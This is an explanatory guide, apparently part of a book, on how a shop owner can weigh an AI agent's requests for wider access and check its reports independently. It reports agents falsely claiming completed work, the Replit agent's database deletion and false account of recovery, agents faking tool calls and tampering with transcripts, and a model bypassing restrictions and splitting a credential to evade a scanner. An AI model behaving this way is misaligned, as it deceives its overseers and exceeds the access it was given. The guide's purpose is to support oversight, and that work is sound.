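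The owner can still learn something from a coarser message. Suppose the agent says "low" when the best budget is under $300 and "high" when it is over $300. The owner responds with the middle of each interval, $150 or $650. When the best budget is exactly $300, the agent would like $400, which is equally far from both. It prefers $150 when the best budget is below $300 and $650 when the best budget is above $300, so it has no reason to misreport. With this much bias, the agent can't credibly convey more than these two messages. If it preferred a budget $250 or more above the best amount, even these two messages would not be credible.

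Now suppose the owner can only grant or refuse access to payments, and the agent gains from a grant whether or not it can recognise a forged invoice. If the message "I have verified every supplier" made her more likely to agree, the agent would send it in either case. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and a rational owner would ignore the message. Game theorists call this babbling. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a fully truthful equilibrium exists when the two sides have the same interests, and that communication is worth no more than babbling when their interests are exactly opposed.

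Whether an AI agent resembles this sender depends mainly on its training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. If the grader sees a convincing summary but not the record of the work, a false claim of completion can score as well as a true one, and an honest admission that the work is unfinished may score worse. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites similar evidence from simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, in which software agents learned by reinforcement to play Crawford and Sobel's game. The agents' messages tended to become less informative as the conflict of interest grew.

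There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. *Truthful AI Advisors* points out that the language models it tests did not learn inside such a game. They bring habits from human writing and from other training, some of which rewards honesty. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of incomplete reviews, so their reports carried some information. But that test offered no extra access in return for a good report, so it can't show whether agents would exaggerate to get more access.

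A model can also make false claims without pursuing a reward. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported. Doing the work and reporting it would then always have occurred together in training, so a model might keep reporting completion on longer tasks that it doesn't finish. They tested neither this explanation nor the reward-based one. Training that rewards admissions has not solved the problem, since the GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI's change, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

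Another objection is that not all talk is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A human bookkeeper falls somewhere in between, because she could lose her job if her employer discovered a false report. An agent faces no such penalty unless its developer penalises false claims in training. The shop owner can withdraw access if she catches a false claim, but this may not change how the same model reports its work in the next shop.

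It is therefore doubtful that the cheap-talk model describes how agents produce their reports, but it still gives owners a good reason not to grant more access in return for favorable reports that nobody checks. Knowing about the incentive may not be enough to protect the owner. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes a pattern called credulity, in which people trust messages too much even though they know what the sender stands to gain.

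### Explanations of reasoning

An operator can sometimes compare what an agent says it did with a record of its actions, but there is usually no such record of why it did it. If the agent says it cut the price of a stockpot because a competitor had done so, the operator can look up the competitor's price, but a matching price doesn't prove that the agent acted for that reason.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like a transcript of how they reached the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

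In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. In some questions, for example, they suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion and gave other, plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length. They gave a model the same question with and without a hint and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An operator who read the reasoning to find out what had influenced the answer would usually have missed the hint.

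These tests show that an influence's absence from a model's reasoning proves little, but reasoning that does reveal a problem can be very informative. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitoring model caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, which made its reasoning less useful as evidence.

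By 2026, developers were also reporting on how accurately agents describe their work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, score false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding traffic. Such audits can show whether an agent did what it said it did, but not whether the reasons it gave were the real ones.

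Records of actions can also be unreliable evidence if an agent can alter them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

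### A deleted database and a false report about recovery

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent more than a week building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to his company, SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop making changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

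The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false. Lemkin wrote in a July 18 post, reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version, had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback himself. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature as covering database changes. Lemkin could have checked the claim there, but SaaStr admits that the agent's answer nearly prevented the recovery.

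The agent may not have known about the rollback feature, though Lemkin called its answer a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and SaaStr also lists the missing documentation among the causes. Without that knowledge, the agent might have called recovery impossible whether or not it was, so its answer was worth very little as evidence. Agents in OverclaimBench admitted gaps only when gaps existed, at least on the assumption used above, but the Replit case shows that an agent can also be wrong when it reports bad news.

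A false report can involve error, overclaiming or intent to deceive. An agent makes an error when it says something false because it lacks or has misunderstood the relevant information. It overclaims when its report conflicts with its own record, whatever the cause. It intends to deceive only if it had the correct information and made the statement to create a false belief. These can overlap, since an agent may overclaim through a careless summary or on purpose.

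The statement about recovery looks most like an error, but Lemkin also made more serious complaints. TechTarget quotes a post from July 17, the day before he posted about the deletion, in which he accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and of lying about a software test. If the agent claimed that a test had passed when its own record showed a failure, it was overclaiming. Whether it meant to deceive him is harder to establish, because an agent might also invent data just to fill an empty page. The public accounts aren't enough to determine its intent, since they rely largely on Lemkin's posts and what appear to be screenshots of the chat.

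The agent's later confession doesn't settle it either. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, and it said yes. That was a leading question, and language models tend to echo views the user has expressed. Masad's public confirmation that the agent had deleted the data is much better evidence. The agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the disaster 95 out of 100. These answers give no independent information about what caused the deletion, even though they resemble a remorseful employee's.

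OverclaimBench contains a less dramatic example of error combined with overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, as it would appear in the standard argument, certified the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it without checking what was on the page. If so, its claim to have checked every line was false, but it need not have intended to mislead.

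The distinction affects what might prevent the next false report. Better documentation could correct an agent that lacks information about a backup, but wouldn't help with one that had the right information and reported something else. The operator can often decide what to do next without knowing the cause. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, he "would have challenged" the agent's account of the database. If the shop's agent reports that a deleted price list is gone for good, the owner can look for a backup before she works out why the agent reported that.

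## How to assess a request for more access

The shop owner can't tell from the agent's reports whether it would handle supplier payments well, but she can settle much of the decision without those reports by finding out what the payments require, what the new access would allow and how much she could lose. She will then know how strong the evidence about the agent itself has to be.

### Six questions in order

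1. Which task needs this access? The owner should be able to name something the agent can't finish now, such as paying invoice 2207 by Friday. "Managing supplier relationships" is too vague. If no current task needs the access, she can refuse and wait until one does.
2. What is the narrowest grant that would do? She might let the agent prepare payments for her to release, or pay only one supplier.
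3. What is the worst this access permits? She should consider everything the agent could do with it, whatever it says it plans to do, and include the access it already has. Permission to edit suppliers' bank details does limited harm alone, but combined with permission to pay, it is enough to send money to a stranger.
4. Can she undo the damage? Usually yes for a price, but perhaps not for a bank transfer.
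5. What evidence comes from outside the agent? Her bank statement and the suppliers' own confirmations count. The agent's 12% doesn't.
6. When does the grant expire? It can end on a date, after a number of uses, or when the agent finishes the task.

Asking first about the task and the least access it requires saves work, because the answers often reduce the request to something she can approve without knowing much about the agent. If the agent will only draft emails that she sends herself, she may need hardly any evidence about it. For a larger request, the evidence she needs depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely she is to be able to undo it.

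An expiry date also protects her when the agent's work changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to uploading its changes to a shared repository. The agent and its tools are the same, but its next action has more serious consequences. Zhang and Zhang suggest tying access to the phase of the task, so that the agent needs a new decision before it enters the next phase.

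### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list least privilege among their principles for secure systems. It means that every program and every user should have only the privileges their job requires. A program with few privileges does less damage if it contains an error or an attacker takes it over, so the principle makes sense without assuming that anyone is dishonest. They also define a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. The owner's question about the task serves that purpose.

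A request for access can go far beyond what the task needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. A read-only billing role lets someone see what the company spends, while a full administrator can typically delete systems, create users and change everyone else's permissions. The automated reviewer blocked the action because the role did not match the request.

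Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose that role. An administrator can also read bills, so the task would have succeeded, and checking only that the bills were visible wouldn't have revealed the extra access. Unlike missing access, extra access doesn't cause an error message, and it shows no symptoms until something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to compare the requested access with what the task needs before approving it.

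There isn't always a single narrowest grant of access. Zhang and Zhang point out that two workable plans can need different access, neither of which includes the other. To confirm a delivery, the shop's agent could read the owner's email or the warehouse records. The owner would have to decide which is worse to expose, and the warehouse records are probably safer.

Software can also make narrow grants difficult. According to Anthropic, about half of the command-line users of its coding agent have written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. If the owner's bank offers only full access or none, the narrowest grant available may be to let the agent prepare payments for her to release.

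### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each payment the agent handles saves the owner $20 worth of time, and each wrong payment costs her $5,000. If the agent gets a share p of payments wrong, her average gain per payment in dollars is

20 − 5,000 × p

This is positive when p is below 20/5,000, or 0.4%. In general, access is worth granting when

failure rate < benefit per task / loss per failure

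To judge whether the agent is below that limit, she can count payments she has checked herself. If its failure rate is p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. She therefore needs about 750 correct payments in a row to bring the bound down to 0.4%.

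A limit of $200 per payment changes the calculation:

| | No cap | $200 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per payment | $20 | $20 |
| Loss per wrong payment | $5,000 | $200 |
| Break-even failure rate | 0.4% | 10% |
| Clean payments needed | About 750 | About 30 |
| Time needed at five payments a week | Almost three years | Six weeks |

Until she has enough clean payments, she has to check each one, so the agent saves her little time. If checking uses up the whole $20, the trial costs $15,000 without the cap, as much as three wrong payments, and $600 with it. Lowering the possible loss is a much cheaper way to justify access than waiting for a long record.

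A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. She would then need nearly 1,200 payments without the cap, or 47 with it.

The upper bound is deliberately cautious. In the Beta(1,1) model of trust, the expected failure rate after n clean payments is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.4% after 248 payments, about a third as many as the upper bound requires. But with so few failures to learn from, this estimate depends heavily on the starting belief.

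Both calculations assume that each payment has the same, independent chance of going wrong. An agent that saves the wrong bank details for a supplier will repeat the error every month, and a new version of the underlying model may have a different failure rate. The owner must also be able to recognise a failure when she checks, but a forged invoice may look fine until the real supplier complains. The break-even rule also treats losing $5,000 as 250 times as bad as losing $20. If a $5,000 loss would close the shop, she should require a lower failure rate.

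Above all, a good record at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes. Thirty payments under $200 might all go to her tape and paper bag suppliers. Larger invoices may come from importers she uses twice a year, and a fraudster has more reason to forge a $5,000 invoice than a $150 one. The agent's training could also make it handle large payments differently, which small payments wouldn't reveal. If she raises the cap to $1,000, the break-even rate falls to 2% and she needs about 150 clean payments, which can include the first 30 only if they resemble the new ones.

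She could collect more relevant evidence by having the agent prepare large payments without sending them. That would test whether it can recognise a forged invoice, although it might behave differently once it can send payments.

A $200 cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, since 25 payments of $200 come to $5,000. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested splitting spending into smaller payments on the reference software for a payment protocol for agents. Two payments that were each within budget both went through unless the software using the protocol kept a running total. Their own system requires fresh approval once a user has more than five actions, or more than $200 in total, within ten minutes.

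### A ceiling that no record can raise

The break-even rule tells the owner when to grant more access, but she also needs to decide where the increases end. A ceiling is a limit that she sets and that no performance by the agent can raise. Zhang and Zhang express it as

active access = proposed access ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only what appears in both sets remains. Suppose the ceiling allows the agent to change prices and pay known suppliers up to $200. If the agent proposes to change prices, pay those suppliers and issue refunds, it gets the first two. It can't issue refunds, however good its reasons are, because the ceiling doesn't allow them.

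The system can always reduce access. Any increase, up to the ceiling, requires the evidence the operator specified when she granted access. Only a new grant from her can change the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang prove that a changing agent can't cause protected effects outside the ceilings its user has set. The proof has four premises:

- Software outside the agent checks every action that could have a protected effect.
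- An action never does more than the request that the software checked.
- All access in use, including access the agent passes to helper agents, lies within a ceiling the user set.
- The agent can't change the software that does the checking.

An action's effects stay within what the agent requested, the request stays within the agent's active access, and that access stays within the ceiling. This argument doesn't rely on evidence about the agent, so it holds even if that evidence is false. An agent that faked every test could raise its active access to the ceiling but no further.

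A rule that raises the limit automatically based on the agent's record gives no such protection. Suppose the owner doubles the $200 cap after every ten reports of success. After 50 reports the cap is $6,400 and still growing. The amount she can lose then depends on how many successes the agent can report, whatever the cap is today. To guarantee a limit below the ceiling, she needs to require evidence that the agent can't produce with its current access, such as an outside test or her own signature, before the cap rises.

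The premises can be false for ordinary reasons. If the owner's email contains her bank password and the agent can read it, the agent may be able to pay without going through the software that checks payments. If the "pay invoice" tool also saves whatever bank details the invoice contains, it does more than the request shows.

Zhang and Zhang also warn that access tends to rise gradually to the maximum allowed, because the evidence that justified an increase doesn't disappear by itself. They suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, since the agent can earn the permissions back the same way.

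The paper is a formal analysis without measurements, and it offers no general method for choosing a ceiling. The owner could base the ceiling on the greatest loss she could accept if all her evidence about the agent were wrong. The paper's approach also limits individual effects without controlling how information moves between them. An agent with permission to read the customer list and send newsletters could stay below the ceiling and still put customers' addresses in a newsletter.

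### When a good record stops applying

A record of clean payments can be accurate and still be weak evidence about the present. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. His example is a trading agent tested in a calm market. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still correct, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Software can then lower the agent's limits or require human approval. It can restore access, always under a ceiling, when new evidence supports doing so or the old evidence applies again.

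The kitchenware shop's orders also change with the season, so thirty payments made without error to six regular suppliers in spring may not predict how well the AI system will handle payments in November, when the owner orders from a dozen new ones.

Shajari's system also rejects outdated approvals. It numbers each version of the agent's access. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and its limit shrinks while the order waits in a queue. The current version is now 42, so the software rejects the order and requires a new decision. Without this check, the order could go through under the old limit.

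In Zhang and Zhang's model, by contrast, each grant lists the changes that leave it in force, such as a minor update to the agent's instructions, and any other change suspends the grant. Suspension is simpler, but it stops the agent even when the change is harmless. Shajari's approach can reduce just the affected access, but it responds only to changes the software observes and dependencies someone has described. He tested it in one prototype with a simulated broker, so there is no evidence yet that it works in other businesses.

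### Approving one exact action

The owner can approve each payment that is too large or unusual for a standing grant. Kodathala and colleagues studied whether such an approval covers what the agent then does. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, the action could be changed after approval. They built a system that stores the exact action on a separate computer, shows it to the user, and carries out only the stored version. Each approval expires and can be used only once.

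The system writes its own description of the action and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. In one test, a user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. The 15 language models acting as approvers all accepted the agent's description, which omitted the extra recipient, but all refused when they saw the system's.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the system's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, though mostly because the test materials contained obvious placeholder text. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often a shop owner would notice the same attacks.

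The user can also choose to allow similar actions. The system keeps the recipient and account fixed, caps the amount per action, the total amount and the number of uses, and sets an expiry date. This is close to a well-designed standing grant for one supplier, but a careless approval then covers several actions. In a simulation with an approver who often didn't read requests, attempts to stretch an approval to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time without this option and 70% with it.

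Exact approval doesn't affect actions that the rules allow without approval, and it can't stop a person from approving a bad payment that the screen describes correctly. A ceiling complements it by limiting how much such mistakes can cost.

### What a run of requests can reveal

The owner can learn more from several requests together than from any one of them. Four explanations are worth separating:

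| Explanation | What she would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The first grant was too small | Requests come early, concern steps in the original task, and stop once she grants them |
| The task has grown | Each request follows a change she can point to, such as a new supplier |
| The agent has a trained habit of asking | Similar requests appear whatever the task, and the agent often does as well without the access |
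| It accumulates access beyond its need | It leaves earlier permissions unused, asks for lasting access when temporary access would do, and returns to refused requests in a new form |

These signs are only suggestive, and more than one explanation can be true. An agent trained to ask when in doubt may ask often without gaining anything from the access. An agent may also have unused permissions because its owner granted more than it requested.

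An agent's response to a refusal is often the most informative sign. If it finishes the work just as well, it didn't need the access. If it stops and names the step it can't complete, the owner can check whether that step is blocked. If it reaches the refused result by another route, the refusal didn't limit it, and the owner needs a limit that the surrounding software enforces.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this last behavior in a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions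 and then posted on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran.

In the GitHub case, the model was following one of two conflicting instructions, and in the other case it was trying to solve the problem it had been given. Neither case shows that the model sought access for its own sake. A model that persists at a task can take the same actions as one that is accumulating access, but the owner can enforce the limit without deciding which it was doing.

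Continuing after a refusal can also be harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly when the automated reviewer blocks it. The owner can tell a safer way from a workaround only by looking at what the agent did.

She should also look at the total access the agent now has. Zhang and Zhang describe how two changes, each harmless alone, can together open a connection to the outside. If an agent got permission in March to read supplier emails, in May to edit supplier records and in July to pay invoices, a forged email could redirect a payment, even though each request seemed reasonable at the time. A monthly review would list every permission, when the agent last used it and which current task needs it.

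### Requests to remove a check

The owner should assess a request to remove a check on the agent separately from a request to do more work. For example, the agent might ask her to turn off the bank's payment alerts because they clutter her inbox, or to let it edit the payment log to correct typing errors. Either change would make missing money harder to notice, even though it wouldn't give the agent more to spend.

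The break-even rule can't justify such a change, because it counts only payments that someone has checked. If the owner turns off the alerts after 30 clean payments and has no other check, she may never find out if the 31st goes wrong. The proof about ceilings also no longer holds if the agent can weaken the software that enforces them. Zhang and Zhang therefore say that changes to approval rules, logs and similar safeguards must go through a route outside the agent's current authority.

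Some requests would remove a check, though their wording doesn't show it. Anthropic's users wrote broad rules for Python that would have let commands skip the automated reviewer, so the software suspends those rules while the reviewer is on. In the shop, permission to "manage notifications" might include the bank alerts. For any request, the owner can ask whether it would change what she sees or who can stop a payment.

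An agent may still be right that a check is badly designed. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitoring for the long-running model strict and later adjusted it to interrupt less often. If the alerts are too frequent, the owner could replace them with one daily summary that still comes from the bank. She should decide based on her own count of useful and useless alerts, and get both the summary and the alerts for a week before turning the alerts off.

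### Withdrawing and restoring access

The owner can reduce the agent's access without first proving that it did something wrong. If a payment looks odd, she can stop all payments and then investigate. She should also cancel queued payments and end the agent's open sessions, in case either still relies on the old permission.

OpenAI's account of the long-running model, published in July 2026, gives an example of withdrawal and return. The company had let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring. After incidents such as those with GitHub and the credential, it paused access and made several changes:

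- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work, can pause it, and alerts the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

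This is OpenAI's own account, and the company doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of actions the safeguards caught. The model also wouldn't necessarily try the same thing again in a replay. One of the misses that OpenAI classed as low severity was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, so several quiet weeks in one limited deployment are weak evidence about other settings.

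Still, the shop owner can use the same sequence. Suppose the agent paid a forged invoice for $180. She stops its payments and finds out how the forgery got through. Perhaps the agent checked the supplier's name but not the bank account, so she sets the payment software to reject any account that isn't already on file. While the agent can only prepare payments, she tests it with the same forged invoice, several new forgeries and some genuine invoices. If it handles them well and the software blocks the wrong accounts, she can restore access with a $50 cap. She then restarts her count of clean payments, because the earlier count came from a different setup and may no longer apply.

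Passing the replay shows that she has fixed a known problem, but it gives little evidence about other kinds of failure. She should therefore restore access in stages even if the agent gets every test invoice right.

### The cost of refusing too much

At five payments a week, refusing the payment request for a year means the owner forgoes $20 on each of 260 payments, or $5,200. That is slightly more than one wrong payment would cost her without a cap. If the agent's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would save her an average of $15 per payment after expected losses, so refusing for a year would cost her about $3,900. She can't know the failure rate in advance, but refusing still means giving up the savings.

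Refusing or interrupting too often can also make a system less safe. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that its engineers had been bypassing permission checks entirely because they were tired of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start with permission checks turned off. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they can't easily inspect or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they found no way to approve actions in advance.

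The benefit of wider access is harder to measure than the number of interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated review complete about 25% more proposed code changes. But those customers may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. The shop owner's $20 is also an estimate, which she can improve by timing herself for a few weeks.

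She could grant part of the request by letting the agent make payments of up to $200. The agent could prepare larger invoices, like the earlier ones for $410 and $265, for her to release. If three of her five weekly payments are under $200, the 30 checked payments would take ten weeks, and the agent could then save her about $60 a week.

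## How to check what the system did without relying on its explanation

The 30 trial payments count in the agent's favor only if the owner checks them independently, using evidence that the agent can neither write nor select. If the agent keeps the payment log, it can write a false entry, by mistake or on purpose. If it forwards three bank receipts as examples, the receipts may be genuine, but the agent chose which three she sees. She avoids both problems by logging in to the bank herself and opening the full list of the week's transactions.

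Such checks can establish what the agent did and the state it left, for example that it paid the paper bag supplier $165 or that the casserole dish now costs $48, but not that the new price increased sales.

### Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) took unusual care to separate the agent from the program that measured its results. The agent edited a website, and the program simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The two ran on separate networks with no connection between them and shared only the finished web pages, which the simulator could read but not change.

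They also tested the barrier before each run, using a secret piece of text that only the simulator's side held. Their own computer could fetch the text, but the agent couldn't get it over the network or find it in its files. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output for the text and never found it.

The shop owner can copy this on a small scale. She keeps her bank login away from the agent, then puts a nonsense word in the folder where she saves her statements and asks the agent to find the word. If the agent finds it, the agent can reach her evidence. A failed search is only weak reassurance, because the agent may not have looked everywhere.

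### Comparing the claimed result with the actual one

A state check compares the agent's claim with the account, database or file that the task should have changed. The owner needs copies of the product list from before and after the work so she can compare them and list the differences. If the agent reports 600 price changes and she finds 640, she knows it did something it didn't report.

The earlier copy shows whether the result was already there before the agent started. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for agents and breaks each task into small conditions that a program can test. A run passes only if every condition holds at the end. The software also tests the conditions before the agent starts and revises the task if they are already met, because otherwise an agent that did nothing could pass. If the stockpot already cost $60 yesterday, today's price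 of $60 doesn't show that the agent updated it.

Advani used state checks to measure how often agents claim success after failing. One of the two test collections was AppWorld, which simulates apps such as email, payments and shopping. Programs tested whether each task had left the right data behind. The agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording.

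Advani counted only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, and left out runs that ended without a report. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agents recorded success 1,425 times (75.8%). The published counts imply that these designs claimed success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false. The agents never recorded failure after completing a task, so a claim of success was only about 1.3 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

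The AppWorld agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The other collection, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and included newer models. In one kind of failure, an airline's agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no refund. Agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failures (36%). The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

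The rate was just under half in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the data include only one such setting, with 15 false claims.

More recent models still claim to have completed tasks they failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled robot arms in tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failures, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, found much lower rates of 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% for three agent configurations. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, partly because some *CodeActionBench* runs hit a limit before the agent could report anything.

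A state check can pass even when the agent didn't follow procedure. Advani cites research by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark counted as successes. In the shop, the bank statement may show that the right supplier received the right amount even if the agent never compared the invoice with the delivery. Some work, such as comparing forty competitors' prices, also leaves no state to inspect.

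### Comparing the report with an outside log

A log kept outside the agent can fill part of that gap because it records steps as well as results. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone checks the records, Zhao requires the firm to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, which records would settle whether the claim is true, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding.

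The firm's statement then becomes narrower. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person must have approved beforehand a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail system each write a separate log.

For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail system delivered the message, but the server recorded no matching permission. This one email is enough to contradict the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. For a third email, the server's log for that hour is missing, so nobody can tell whether the email met the policy. To support the whole claim, the firm must show that the logs captured every relevant email and that each one complied.

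The shop owner can do the same with the agent's weekly payment list and her bank statement, but she has to compare them in both directions. She can find payments that the agent reported but never made by looking for each listed payment on the bank statement. To find payments it made but never reported, such as a sixth payment when the agent listed only five, she has to check each payment on the statement against the list.

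An outside log doesn't record actions that bypass it, and it may omit important details. Zhao points out that a draft standard for authorising agents requires logs to include the action but doesn't require details such as the recipient. If a log records only that the agent "sent a payment" at 10:02, the owner can't tell from it that the money went to the wrong account. Even complete logs can't show what a person understood when they clicked "confirm".

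### What a signed log proves

Some products offer logs designed to reveal tampering. Many use hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data and that change if the data changes. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the previous one, so editing a record breaks every later link, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) illustrates. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain after an edit, but storing the latest hash with an outside party, a practice called anchoring, would expose this.

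Digital signatures add evidence of which key signed a record. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software a computer has loaded. An outsider can then check that the expected logging program was running and that nobody had modified it.

These methods can prove that a record is unaltered, but not that the action was right. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that anchored hashes establish a record's existence and integrity, not its authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. If the agent pays $180 to a forger and signs an accurate record of the payment, the record will pass these checks even though the payment was a mistake.

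An unaltered log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects the events it receives but explicitly doesn't aim to ensure that all events reach it. Zhao cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent system's records. A hash chain on the system's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the system flagged all 28. A hash chain detects only changes made after an entry is sealed, so it can't show that an entry was false or missing from the start.

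Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whoever receives an agent's request should write the record of it. If the agent sends a payment order, for example, the bank signs a receipt of what it received, encrypts it for the owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner then doesn't have to trust the agent or the company that runs it. However, the bank would have to adopt the system, and its receipt wouldn't show whether the invoice being paid was genuine.

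### Planting errors and impossible tasks

The owner can also give the agent a task whose answer she already knows. Smyth and colleagues did this when they hid defects in the files for OverclaimBench. The shop owner might put ten wrong purchase costs in the product list, record them on paper, and ask the agent to find every error.

Suppose the agent finds eight of the ten errors she planted, along with 12 that she didn't plant. If it also catches 80% of real errors, the list originally contained about 12/0.8 = 15 real errors, and three remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. The agent's true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, which would put the original number of real errors between 12 and 27. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If hers are obvious typing mistakes and the real ones are outdated supplier discounts,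 the agent may have missed far more than she thinks.

Giving an agent an impossible task tests its honesty more directly. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents files they couldn't open, files without the needed information, and requests to download documents that didn't exist. Because the researchers knew the agent couldn't complete the task as requested, they only had to read its final report to check its honesty. One agent was asked to download and summarise the proceedings of a 2033 physics meeting. It saved an error message in place of the document, wrote a summary anyway, and reported that it had finished.

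The shop owner could ask her agent to update its costs from a price list the supplier never sent. An honest agent would tell her there is no such list.

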